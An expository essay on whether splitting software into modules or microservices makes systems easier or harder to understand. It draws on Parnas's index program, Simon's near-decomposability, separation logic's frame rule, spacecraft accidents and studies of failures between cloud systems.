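# Whether decomposed software systems are easier or harder to understand and inspect

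## What it means to split a system, and what it means to understand one

Decomposing software means dividing a program into parts that people can write, change and read separately. Almost every large program has such parts, but engineers disagree about how firmly to separate them, and especially about whether to run them as separate programs that communicate over a network. Separation keeps each part small enough for one person to read, but it also spreads the system's behaviour across the parts, so a single customer's order may pass through several programs on several machines. Engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about whether decomposition makes software easier or harder to understand.

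### Modules, monoliths and services

A module is a part of a program that other parts use only through a stated interface, which lists the operations the module offers, the inputs each one takes and the results it returns. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, listed comprehensibility among the benefits that programmers expected from modules: "it should be possible to study the system one module at a time". He also pointed out that two quite different divisions of a program could yield identical running code, so a module boundary in the text that people read may not exist in the program that runs.

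A service is a part of a system that runs as its own program and that other parts call over a network. A monolith is a system that its developers build and run as one program, whether or not it is divided into modules. In a microservice architecture, many small services, usually owned by different teams, make up one application. Lewis and Fowler (2014), in *Microservices*, described the style from projects they had seen or worked on and admitted that it had no precise definition. Dragoni and colleagues (2016), in a paper also titled *Microservices*, tried to be more rigorous and defined a monolith as an application whose modules cannot run independently. The word "service" is still used loosely. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that a service at Meta covers one business use case, but that developers have a lot of freedom to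 decide what counts as one, and that some older software covers several use cases and still runs as a single service. The number of services is therefore a poor measure of how finely a system is divided.

Module boundaries and service boundaries don't always coincide, though people often talk as if they did. *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues at Google, 2023) blames many of the troubles of microservices on confusing how developers write code with how they deploy it. In the paper's prototype, developers write one program out of modular components, and supporting software assigns each component to a machine. If two components share a process, a call between them is an ordinary function call. If they sit on different machines, the same line of code sends a message over the network.

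Fagbola (2026), in *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, combined a banking system's nine services into three programs built from the same code, with five services in one program and four split between the other two. Fagbola ran 47 financial test cases six times on both the original and consolidated editions, and every case had the same outcome in both, including matching ledgers. The study covered one platform, in an emulation of its cloud deployment, and Fagbola claims equivalence only for the tested requests. It still clearly shows that a monolith can be modular, and that the same modules can run together or apart.

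People also split systems for reasons that have little to do with reading them. Ghemawat and colleagues surveyed infrastructure teams at Google, where developers gave four main reasons for splitting an application. Three were to scale the pieces separately, to contain crashes, and to release the pieces at different times. The fourth, to get clearer boundaries in the code, is the only one about understanding the system.

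### One purchase, in one program and in four services

Take an online shop. When a customer presses "buy", the checkout must take the payment, reserve the goods from stock and book a delivery.

Suppose that the shop is a monolith with four modules: checkout, payment, stock and delivery. The checkout code calls a payment function, waits for it to finish, then calls a stock function, then a delivery function. While all this runs, the computer keeps a call stack, the list of functions that have started and not yet finished, with the place in the code from which each one was called. If the stock module fails on order 1041, the error report contains something like this:

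```
reserve_item    stock module       line 212
place_order     checkout module    line 48
handle_click    web page module    line 15
```

An engineer who reads the stack trace from the bottom up learns that a click led to `place_order`, which at line 48 called `reserve_item`, which failed at line 212. The payment function does not appear because it had already finished. The trace lists only calls still in progress, so the engineer needs the program's log to see what happened earlier. There is only one trace and one log to read. The program can also write its own records of the payment and the reservation in a single database transaction, so that if either fails, the database discards both.

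Now suppose the four modules are four services, each on its own machine with its own database. The checkout makes a remote call to the payment service, sending a request over the network and waiting for the answer. The checkout's call stack stops at the line that sent the request, and whatever the payment service did next is in another stack and another log. No single transaction covers all four databases either. Lewis and Fowler describe the usual substitute, a compensating operation. For example, if the stock service finds that the item has run out after the card has been charged, some code has to issue a refund.

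When Waldo, Wyant and colleagues compared remote and local calls in *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), the remote calls were four to five orders of magnitude slower. They regarded this delay as the least fundamental difference. The difference they thought nobody could hide from the programmer was partial failure, in which one machine or network link fails while the rest carry on and no part of the system can determine what went wrong. A local function, they wrote, "may not complete normally, but it always completes", whereas a remote call may get no response.

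Say the checkout asks the payment service to charge £40 and hears nothing. The request may have got lost on the way. The payment service may have crashed before it charged the card, or just after. It may have charged the card and sent a reply that went astray, or it may only be slow. From the checkout's side all of these look the same. Engineers therefore set a timeout, the longest time that a caller will wait for a request to complete, and often add a retry, which sends the same request again. Retries get a system through brief faults, but as the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns, a timeout does not prove that the remote action failed to happen. If the card had already paid, the retry charges it again. (Amazon's engineers use "partial failure" in a looser sense, for a spell in which only some requests succeed. The shop's trouble is partial failure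 as Waldo and colleagues meant it.)

Waldo and colleagues describe a similar problem with a work queue. A programmer whose application kept crashing on timeouts changed it to retry until it succeeded. The timeouts almost vanished, but some jobs began to run more than once. A better queue would not have helped, because the standard interface had no place for a request number, and so nothing distinguished a repeated request from a new job. The shop can use such a number if the payment interface allows it. The checkout attaches the order number to each charge, and the payment service returns its earlier result when it receives the same number again. This makes the charge idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Both services have to follow this arrangement, so reading the code of only one is not enough to show that it works.

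A monolith still has some of these problems, because the customer's browser connects over a network in either design. Fagbola repeatedly killed the program that posts payments while clients were using it. Neither edition lost a payment it had acknowledged, but in some runs of both, the system committed a payment for which the client saw an error. Splitting the shop into four services adds three more places where this can happen.

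### Four things a person may want to do

Someone who calls a system hard to understand may be struggling with any of four tasks.

One way to understand a system is to read a single part of it. For example, an auditor may want to find out whether the payment code ever stores card numbers by reading only that code and the interfaces it uses. A service boundary can help. Lewis and Fowler observed that most programming languages have no good way to publish an interface, so in a monolith often only documentation and discipline keep other modules out of payment's internals. But the nine banking services in Fagbola's study share their data stores and depend on a common library that contains the posting engine, so anyone auditing one service must also read the library.

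Another job is finding out what happened to one request. Suppose a customer complains that order 1041 charged her twice. In the monolith, an engineer searches one log. With four services, the engineer has to match up entries from four logs, unless the system already keeps a trace, which records a request's path through the services that handled it. Guessing the cause from outside the system is risky. When Fagbola killed the transactions service in the nine-service edition, reads from the customers service also failed for about 16 seconds. The logs showed that the customers service had been idle and needed about 13 seconds for its first answer, while the test client gave up after 5. Without the logs, the failed reads would look like a result of killing the transactions service.

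Then the engineer may want to reproduce the double charge and check that a repair works. Lewis and Fowler noted that a developer can, with some care, run a whole monolith on a laptop. Ghemawat and colleagues called end-to-end testing on a local copy of a many-service application an engineering feat. Timing makes reproduction harder, because the reply has to be lost in the short interval after the charge. Even a deliberate crash does not guarantee this. In Fagbola's experiment, the same crash left a committed payment and a client-side error in some runs but not in others.

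The hardest task is usually predicting how the whole system will behave under new conditions. Say the shop plans a sale and expects ten times the usual orders, on a day when the bank may be slow. If the checkout tries the payment service up to three times, and the payment service tries the bank up to three times for each request, one click can send the bank nine calls just when it is struggling. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and the number nine appears in neither service's code. Behavior also depends on things outside the code. After a crash, Fagbola's nine-service edition could not post payments for a median of 57.9 seconds, against 17.2 for the consolidated one. Both ran the same source, but the replacement service had a quarter of a processor to restart on and the consolidated program had a whole one, which a reader of the source would not see. The split also had an advantage in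 this test, since the accounts and users services kept answering throughout, while all five modules of the consolidated edition went down together.

A design can make one of these tasks easier and another harder. Moving payment into its own service gives the auditor a firmer boundary but makes it harder for the engineer to investigate the double charge. A claim that a split system is easier or harder to understand therefore needs to specify the task, and much of the dispute comes from people who have different tasks in mind.

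Inspecting a system means establishing from available evidence what it did or is doing. Understanding it means being able to predict what it will do, including in cases nobody has yet seen. A shop with excellent records can show exactly how order 1041 went wrong even if nobody on its staff can predict how the sale will affect the bank. An engineer who knows the design thoroughly may predict that lost replies cause double charges but, without logs, be unable to tell whether a particular customer was charged twice. Huye and colleagues give a small example from Meta's traces. If two calls ran one after the other in one trace, that trace can't show whether they must do so in others.

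The other distinction is between component-level claims, which are about one part alone, and system-level claims, which are about the behaviour the parts produce together. "The payment service charges the card once for each request" is a component-level claim, and "The customer pays once for each order" is a system-level one. In the double-charge case only the first is true, so checking each part separately would not have caught the problem. Dragoni and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that the distinguishing behaviour of a microservice architecture comes from how its components combine and coordinate by messages.

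### Three views

One view is that decomposition makes software easier to understand, because a good division hides each design decision inside one module (Parnas's principle of information hiding) and lets a reader learn one small part at a time. The opposing view is that it makes software harder to understand, because the difficulty moves from the parts to the calls between them. Lewis and Fowler, who favour microservices, conceded that when components fit together badly, the complexity moves somewhere "less explicit and harder to control". A third view is that the answer depends on what engineers record where the parts meet. Services with a good record of every call may be easier to inspect than a monolith that logs little, while services without one may be much harder to inspect.

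The views part on these points:

- whether programmers actually read, change and debug code faster or more accurately when it is in separate parts;
- whether anyone can recover the real structure of a large system, which services call which, once it has grown past what one person remembers;
- whether knowing each part lets a person predict the whole, particularly under overload, as with the shop's nine calls to the bank;
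- whether engineers can make a failure happen again when it depended on timing across several machines;
- whether breaking things on purpose brings out behaviour that neither the code nor the records had revealed;
- whether anybody understands the whole when separate teams own the checkout, the payments, the stock and the deliveries.

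## The case that decomposition makes software easier to understand

Programmers who think decomposition helps readers don't claim that every way of dividing a program does. When Parnas wrote in 1972, the programs most often cited as problem systems were already highly modular. He thought the problem was how programmers chose their modules, and he argued this by dividing one small program in two different ways.

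### Parnas's index program

The program takes lines of text and prints every circular shift of every line, in alphabetical order. A circular shift moves the first word of a line to the end, and the program repeats this until the original line would come round again. The lines "red door" and "open the door" have five shifts between them, counting the originals:

```
door open the
door red
open the door
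red door
the door open
```

Such an index groups all lines containing "door" together, wherever the word appears in them. Parnas admitted that a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but he asked readers to treat it as a large project because a really large system would not fit in a paper.

His first version has one module for each step of the processing, which is how he expected most programmers to do it:

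- Input reads the lines and stores them in memory. It packs four characters into each machine word (the unit in which the computer stores data), marks the end of each English word with a special character, and keeps an index of where each line starts.
- Circular shift builds a table with one entry per shift, giving the number of the original line and the address of the shift's first character.
- Alphabetizing builds a second table with the same entries in alphabetical order.
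- Output prints the shifts, using the second table and the stored characters.
- Master control runs the other four in turn.

In the second version, each module hides a design decision from the rest:

- Line storage holds the text. Other modules reach it only through functions such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w of line r.
- Input reads the lines and calls line storage to store them.
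- Circular shifter gives the impression of a second store that holds all the shifts. `CSCHAR(l,w,c)` returns character c of word w of shift l.
- Alphabetizer offers `ITH(i)`, which returns the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order.
- Output prints the shifts, and master control runs the program as before.

Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might well want to change, and worked out which modules each change would touch.

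| Decision that might change | Modules affected, split by step | Modules affected, split by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping a table of shifts instead of writing each one out | Circular shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
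| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

If the programmers decide to save time by storing one character per machine word, they have to change the code for unpacking characters in every module that handles the text in the first version. In the second version, they change only the code inside `CHAR`, which still returns the same character for the same three numbers.

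The same fact makes the second version easier to understand. Take the first line of the printed index, "door open the". In the first version, the output module reads an entry that gives line 2 and the address of the "d" in "door". It unpacks machine words from that address until it reaches the special character, detects the end of line 2, and uses the input module's index to jump back to the start of the line for "open the". It also relies on the alphabetizing module having finished. To understand this code, a reader has to know something about three other modules. In the second version, the output module calls `ITH(1)` and gets 5, because "door open the" is the fifth shift. It then calls `CSCHAR(5,1,1)` and gets "d", `CSCHAR(5,1,2)` and gets "o", and so on. The reader needs to know what these functions and a few others that count words and characters return, but not how they work.

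Parnas concluded that the first version "will only be comprehensible as a whole". He called his view that the second version avoids this "my subjective judgment", and he did not time readers or count their mistakes. Students had used the second version successfully in a class project, but he did not compare them with students who had used the first. His table of changes is firmer evidence because anybody can check it against the module lists, but it concerns ease of change, and he picked the five changes himself. He also reported that he had divided a translator for a small programming language on the same principle, and that the same division worked for a compiler, which translates a whole program before running it, and for several kinds of interpreter, which carry out the program as they read it. A division into the usual steps of a compiler would not have worked for the interpreters.

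David Parnas advised programmers to begin with a list of the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them. He thought the usual starting point, a flowchart, was adequate only for systems of up to about 5,000 to 10,000 instructions.

### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Ten years before Parnas, the social scientist Herbert Simon asked why people can understand large systems of any kind, from cells to economies. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system complex when it has many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily work out the properties of the whole. He thought people could often understand such systems anyway, because many are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within each subsystem and only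 weakly between subsystems.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let *r(i,j)* be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. It is large when the two share a partition, small when a room wall separates them, and zero when they don't touch. If these rates are written in a square grid with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers fall in blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is zero or below some small number ε.

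If one room has cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees and the next has cubicles at 0 and 20, all the same size, then a few hours later both cubicles in the first room are near 20 degrees and both in the second are near 10. Some days later all four are near 15. Simon stated the general principle that each subsystem in systems like this behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer in each room is enough to predict the temperatures of the whole building.

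Simon argued that decomposition makes complex systems comprehensible, because someone studying how two subsystems interact can ignore most of what happens inside each. Someone studying relations between two countries, for example, doesn't have to follow how every citizen of one deals with every citizen of the other. Readers of Parnas's second program can similarly ignore most of what happens inside its line storage module. Packing characters takes many operations within the module, but each call passes only one character in or out.

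Simon also argued that such systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the telephone interrupts him, while the other builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the first would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. He didn't take the number seriously for biology, but he concluded that complex things built out of stable intermediate pieces would appear much sooner than others.

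Simon's parable is about how things are built, and he was careful about extending it to how they are understood. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or it looks hierarchical because the parts that aren't "elude our understanding and observation". Engineers could similarly mistake the tidy parts of a program that they can follow for the whole program.

Simon's argument also requires separate parts to interact only weakly. He identified the groups in a society by who dealt with whom, and remarked that telephone wires allow strong interaction at a distance. By that test, two services on different machines that exchange dozens of messages for every customer click are like cubicles in one room of his building. He allowed exceptions, such as household consumption, which he said has strong links to most other sectors of the economy. The library that all nine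 services share in Fagbola's banking platform is a similar exception.

Another difficulty is that heat flow is linear, so doubling the temperature difference doubles the flow. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his later writing, notes that the 1962 paper does not discuss non-linear causes and that these are a problem for near-decomposability. A service that easily answers 100 requests a second may stop answering entirely at 130, and a link that looked weak on an ordinary day then affects everything that depends on it.

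### Local reasoning and the frame rule

Simon's subsystems are only approximately separate, but for programs that store data in memory, logicians have worked out a condition under which a reader can ignore the rest of the program entirely. Jensen (2014), in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic*, describes the problem as knowing which data a program leaves unchanged as well as which it changes, and thinks this affects informal understanding as much as formal proof.

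The solution, the frame rule, belongs to separation logic, a system for proving facts about programs that share memory. Peter O'Hearn proposed the rule, and Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, sets it out with the following notation:

- `{P} c {Q}` means that if P is true before command c runs, then c makes no memory error, and if c finishes, Q is true afterwards.
- `x ↦ 3` means that the memory under discussion is a single cell, at address x, containing 3. `x ↦ –` means the same with any contents.
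- `P ∗ Q` means that the memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and Q true of the other.

If a programmer has proved the line above the bar, the line below the bar follows:

```
      {P} c {Q}
  -----------------
  {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}
```

The side condition is that c must not modify any variable that occurs free in R. In a simple formula, every variable that appears is free.

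Take the command `[x] := 4`, which stores 4 in the cell at address x. Considering this cell alone, a programmer can prove `{x ↦ –} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}`. Now suppose that a larger program also has a cell at address y that contains 3. Choosing `y ↦ 3` as R, the frame rule gives:

```
{x ↦ – ∗ y ↦ 3}  [x] := 4  {x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3}
```

The programmer can tell that the cell at y still contains 3 without examining the command again, and the same would hold for a million other cells.

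The symbol `∗` requires x and y to be different addresses. An older rule joined the two statements with an ordinary "and", which allows them to be the same. If both are 100, storing 4 at x also replaces the 3 at y, and the conclusion is false. The side condition is needed because a command can make R false without changing any cell in memory. Suppose R is `y ↦ 3` and y is 200. The command `y := 7` leaves the 3 in cell 200, but y now refers to address 7, so `y ↦ 3` is false. The rule does not apply here because R mentions y and the command modifies y.

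Reynolds uses a short program that reverses a list to show what the rule saves. With the older methods, the proof had to state that the two lists the program works on don't overlap. If the larger program held another list that the reversal didn't use, the proof also had to state that this list didn't overlap with either of the others. With `∗`, the proof doesn't mention the extra list.

The rule is sound because `{P} c {Q}` is true only if c cannot make a memory error when it starts in memory described by P. If c touched an address outside that memory, it could make such an error, so a true specification must cover every existing cell that c uses. O'Hearn called these cells the command's footprint.

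The frame rule protects the caller's data from the module. Parnas also wanted programmers to be able to reason about the rest of the program without considering the module's internals. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) explain that otherwise every procedure's specification would have to describe the internal data of any module it might use, and a change to one module's internals would mean rewriting all those specifications. In the index program, the output module's specification would have to describe how characters are packed. *Frame Rule, Local Reasoning and Information Hiding* (Yang, 2011) associates this kind of hiding with a second rule, the hypothetical frame rule.

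Shared data makes local reasoning harder because each part that shares it has to guarantee more. Reynolds considers a tree-copying procedure applied to a tree in which two branches share a piece of memory. A natural specification guarantees a correct copy and an original that still represents the same tree. But the procedure calls itself on one branch at a time, and the specification would permit the first call to rearrange the shared piece in a way that keeps the first branch correct and corrupts the second. The actual procedure doesn't do this, but a reader with only the specification couldn't know that. Reynolds's remedy is a stronger specification, under which any fact about the memory that was true before the copy is still true after it.

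The frame rule as given here doesn't address services running at the same time. Separation logic has a companion rule for commands that run in parallel. If each command has its own proof and they use separate parts of memory, the proofs can be combined. Services that each keep a private database come close to meeting that condition, but they also send one another messages, and a customer's order depends on those messages. In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1997) argued that describing a system as parallel components and reasoning about each separately is "of little use". He wrote this before the frame rule existed, so he wasn't answering it, but his argument is relevant because services are parallel components.

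### The case for services

Parnas's modules depend on programmers respecting their boundaries. Lewis and Fowler argue in *Microservices* that this becomes hard over time in a monolith. They also found that when a monolith covers many areas of a business, individual developers struggle to fit it into their short-term memory. If a shop's software is a monolith, a developer rushing to finish work on deliveries can read the payment module's tables directly, and perhaps nobody will notice until the tables change. If payment is a service with its own database, the developer could still do this, but would need the database's address and password, so it is unlikely to happen by accident.

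Sam Newman argues in the chapter *Microservices* of his *Building Microservices* that drawing service boundaries around parts of the business makes it obvious where the code for a given piece of functionality lives. He also argues that an explicit boundary removes the temptation to let a service grow too large. He declined to set a maximum number of lines, because some languages do more per line than others and some parts of a business are inherently complicated.

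Ownership is the other part of the argument. In the projects that Lewis and Fowler describe, a single team looks after a service for as long as it exists, and often runs it as well as writing it. Its developers see every day how their code behaves with real customers, and may be called at night when it fails. Giving each service its own data also helps. Sales and support departments usually mean slightly different things by "customer", and a single shared database mixes up those meanings. If each department has its own service, the word can have one meaning throughout the code a reader has open.

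This carries over much of Parnas's argument, but not all of it. A network boundary enforces whatever division the designers chose, even a bad one. The shop's four services follow the order of a purchase, which looks a lot like a flowchart. If all four read the same order record, a change to its layout affects all four, just as a change to the packing of characters affected every module in Parnas's first version. The payment service is a good division if it hides something, such as which bank the shop uses or how it stores cards. Lewis and Fowler concede that if the designers divide the system badly, moving work from one component to another is harder across separate programs than inside one.

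Parnas's interfaces are also too fine-grained for a network. To print "door open the", the output module makes at least eleven calls, one for each letter. Inside one program these calls take very little time, and Parnas wanted a tool that would remove that overhead by inserting each function's code wherever another module called it. Remote calls are so much slower that nobody would design a service this way. Lewis and Fowler accept that remote interfaces have to be coarser, with more data in each call, and that this often makes them more awkward to use. The prototype by Ghemawat and colleagues, in which a tool decides where to place each module, is closer to what Parnas had in mind.

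### What the interface has to contain

All these arguments hold only if the interface states everything that callers depend on. Someone reading the checkout code can then stop at the payment interface. If the interface leaves something out, the reader will have to read the payment code too, or will misunderstand the checkout code.

Parnas classed part of his own interface as a design error. He had specified the order in which the circular shifter numbers the shifts, with the original line first and then each rotation in turn. Callers only needed to know that every shift was there once and that they could find the original line for each. Specifying the order ruled out a shifter that produces the shifts already in alphabetical order, which would have made a separate alphabetizing step unnecessary.

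Removing the promise might not have been enough. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer who worked on Google's core libraries, found that even the simplest change could break some distant system. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe through it, whatever its documentation promises. His colleague Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law. Suppose Parnas had withdrawn the promise about order while the code went on numbering the shifts as before. A programmer who noticed that shift 1 was always the first line in its original form might have relied on that. Installing the alphabetical shifter would then have changed shift 1 in the example from "red door" to "door open the" and broken that programmer's code, although every module still met its published interface.

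Callers can also be affected by details they were not meant to depend on. Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) gives the example of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP is meant to hide data loss on the network by resending whatever is lost. On an overloaded network the data still arrives, but so slowly that the losses affect programs using TCP. Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". In the shop, the payment interface may list the inputs and results of a charge but not that a charge takes ten seconds when the bank is busy, even though the checkout's timeout depends on that delay.

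Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* contains a reply to Spolsky that calls his law "overly dogmatic". Its counterexample is software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, which gives the same answers however the processor multiplies. The reply argues that the law is mostly true but misses the point, since without abstractions all code would depend on all other code and nobody could maintain it. That seems right about the value of abstractions, but the arithmetic example covers only the answers. The time taken still depends on the processor, which matters to a caller with a deadline.

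Defenders of decomposition answer that leaks come from bad boundaries, which designers can repair. Parnas treated the leak in his own interface this way. In *Just Enough Microservices* (O'Reilly), a chapter from his later book, Newman asks for "explicit, well-defined, and stable contracts" between services, and singles out shared databases as a problem because they make it hard to change one service without changing others. Lewis and Fowler recommend consumer-driven contracts, in which the teams that call a service write tests for the behavior they rely on, and the service's own team runs those tests with every build. The tests make hidden dependencies visible but don't remove them.

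This is a good answer for data. A private database and a narrow set of functions keep a storage format out of other people's code, and the frame rule shows that a specification can cover every memory cell a command touches. Hyrum's law is also a claim about interfaces with many users. The team running a payment service with three callers inside one company can ask each caller's team what it relies on, which Google could hardly do for its core libraries. The answer becomes less convincing if its defenders count every leak as proof that somebody drew the boundary badly, because then no leak could count as evidence against decomposition.

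The case is weakest on timing. Every call takes time, and no choice of boundary can hide that from a waiting caller. Designers can put a limit in the interface, such as an answer within two seconds. But the payment service can meet that limit only if the bank responds in time, so a reader checking whether the limit is reliable has to look beyond the service to the bank and everyone else calling it that day.

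## The case that decomposition moves the difficulty into the interactions

The bank's delay is a fact about the shop that no single service contains. Critics of decomposition think most of the hard facts about a large system are like this. They argue that splitting a program doesn't reduce the work it has to do. The shop must still charge each customer once, send only goods that somebody has paid for, and refund what it can't send. So if each of the four services is simpler than the monolith was, the rules that made the monolith complicated must now be in the calls between services.

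Fowler (2014) made a cautious version of this argument in *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects*, published the same year that he and Lewis described the microservice style. He agreed that small services are simpler to reason about, but worried that the complexity moves into the connections between them. He prefers a monolith by default.

The argument also applies within a single program. *The microservices fallacy*, a blog post, compares 10,000 lines in a single method with 10,000 methods of two or three lines each. Its author had worked on both kinds of program and found both bad, but the tiny methods worse, because a reader had to jump up and down the call tree dozens of times to follow even the simplest piece of business logic. Iasa Global's *microservice mistakes complexity as a service* quotes the programmer Eran Hammer making the same point: "at some point, someone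 has to put it all together".

### What the shop loses

In the monolith, a programmer can read the `place_order` function and see most of the rule that a customer pays once for each order. With four services, the rule is spread across the checkout's order numbers, the payment service's check for repeats and the code that issues refunds. Each part looks sensible by itself, but no file contains the whole rule, and if a different team owns each service, nobody may be responsible for it.

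The split also removes guarantees that programmers had in the monolith. The call stack now ends at the network, and after a timeout the checkout can't determine whether the charge happened. The services also lose their shared transaction. Suppose a complete order leaves three records: a payment, a reservation and a delivery booking. Each may or may not exist, so there are eight combinations. In the monolith, a single transaction allows only two of them, all three records or none. With a separate database for each service, all eight can occur. If the delivery service books a van but its reply gets lost, the checkout may treat the booking as failed, refund the card and put the goods back in stock. The van then comes for an order that no longer exists. If the refund request gets lost too, the customer has paid and receives nothing. Programmers have to anticipate the other six combinations and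 write repair code that the monolith didn't need.

Compilers also check less of a decomposed system. Say the payment team changes the charge operation so that callers must state a currency. In a monolith written in a language that checks types, the program won't compile until somebody updates the checkout to match. If checkout and payment are separate services, their teams build them at different times, and each compiles without errors. The mismatch appears when a customer presses "buy" and the payment service either rejects the request or assumes a currency. Teams can reduce the problem by generating code on both sides from one shared description of the messages, but a checkout built before the change still uses the old description.

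If the checkout sent 40, meaning pounds, to a payment service that expected pence, an ordinary compiler would not detect the error. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 through a similar unit mismatch. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes how the spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere too low after a file used in computing its trajectory gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones.

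### Accidents with no broken part

People who study industrial accidents have a theory of such cases. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, began to develop it after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that two properties made a system prone to accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them as follows:

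- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in ways that nobody planned or expected, so that operators can't see what is happening or can't make sense of it at once.
- Tight coupling means that each part has close links to many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest.

Interactive complexity makes an accident hard to foresee, and tight coupling makes it hard to stop. The shop's double charge involves both. The system's designers planned for retries and knew that replies can get lost, but didn't consider the two together. The second charge follows within seconds, before the staff can intervene.

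Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people shouldn't build such a system if its accidents could be catastrophic. Safety devices didn't reassure him, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The shop's retry is a similar safety device on a small scale, and it charged the card twice.

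Perrow mostly wrote about several small failures that combine, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen without any component failing. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) counts a component as having failed only if it doesn't do what its requirements state. She defines a component interaction accident as one that arises from the way components interact, and every component involved may be meeting its requirements.

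Her example is another spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999. It was to descend on a parachute and then on engines. A magnetic sensor on each of its three legs signalled when the leg touched the ground, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, quotes the review board's measurements of the false signal in two tests and explains that a signal longer than 10 milliseconds could span two readings. The measurements ranged from 7.3 to 26.5 milliseconds, and five of the six were longer than 10.

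The software stored the false touchdown signal in a variable and never cleared it. At 40 metres above the surface, the software began to act on the sensors, found a touchdown already recorded and shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second. This is only the most likely account, because the lander sent no data during its descent that could confirm it. The review board thought the evidence for it compelling but couldn't rule out other causes.

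Whether every component met its requirements is debatable. Engineers knew about the false signal, and an early requirement was that the software ignore it, but that requirement never reached the programmers' specification. A defender of decomposition can therefore blame a defective document, much as Parnas blamed his own interface for promising too much. Leveson blames the overall design, and points out that more reliable legs and software would have made no difference. Either way, an inspector would have found nothing wrong by comparing the software with its specification or by examining the legs. The review board blamed testing for missing the error, because nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

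### Failures between cloud systems

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence from software. It studies cross-system interaction failures, which are caused by discrepancies between independently maintained systems that each behave correctly by their own specifications. It excludes dependency failures, in which one system goes down and another doesn't handle the outage.

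They first read 55 public incident reports from cloud providers: 20 from Google, 20 from Microsoft and all 15 that Amazon had published. They attributed 11 of the 55, or 20%, to interaction failures. Those 11 incidents lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and 8 of them also damaged other services. The reports often lacked detail, so classifying them took some judgement. Providers also usually publish only their worst incidents, so the 20% is weak evidence about everyday faults.

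In one of the Google incidents, a monitoring program that was no longer registered reported that the company's user-ID system was using zero resources. The quota system, which sets how much computing capacity each service can use, treated zero as the expected load and cut the user-ID system's allowance. The user-ID system then went down, which affected YouTube and Gmail. Zero was a valid number for the monitor to send and for the quota system to act on.

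Tang and colleagues looked for causes in the code of seven open-source systems that companies often run together, including Spark and Flink, which process data; Hive, which manages tables of data; HDFS, which stores files; and YARN, which shares out the capacity of a group of machines. From 1,428 reports of serious, resolved problems, they sampled 360 that named at least two of the systems, and two people classified each one independently. Of these, 120 were interaction failures, 26 were dependency failures, and 214 were not cross-system problems.

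| What the systems disagreed about | Failures | Commonest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Data they exchanged | 61 | Descriptions of the data, such as names, addresses, types and formats (50) |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 | One system silently ignored or overrode a setting meant for the connection (18) |
| Control, such as scheduling and sharing out machines | 20 | One system misused the other's interface (13) |

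The researchers looked only at reports that already named two systems, so their study doesn't show that a third of all failures happen at boundaries. Their figure of 37% for open-source software has the same limit. It comes from 39 of 105 reports in an older collection, whose compilers had already labelled all 105 as possibly involving several systems.

Many of the disagreements look trivial. HDFS gives the size of a compressed file as –1. Spark checked that every file's size was at least zero, so its jobs crashed on compressed files. Each rule looks reasonable to someone who reads only one of the two programs.

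A failure between Flink and YARN depended on timing as well. Flink requests containers, which are portions of a machine's memory and processing power, from YARN, and it repeated the request every 500 milliseconds for any it hadn't yet received. This worked as long as YARN responded within that time. When Flink needed a lot of containers, YARN took longer, and Flink requested the outstanding ones again while YARN was still handling the earlier requests, which overloaded YARN with thousands of requests. The developers tried two workarounds, one of which made the 500-millisecond interval adjustable, and rewrote the way Flink starts containers about six months after the first.

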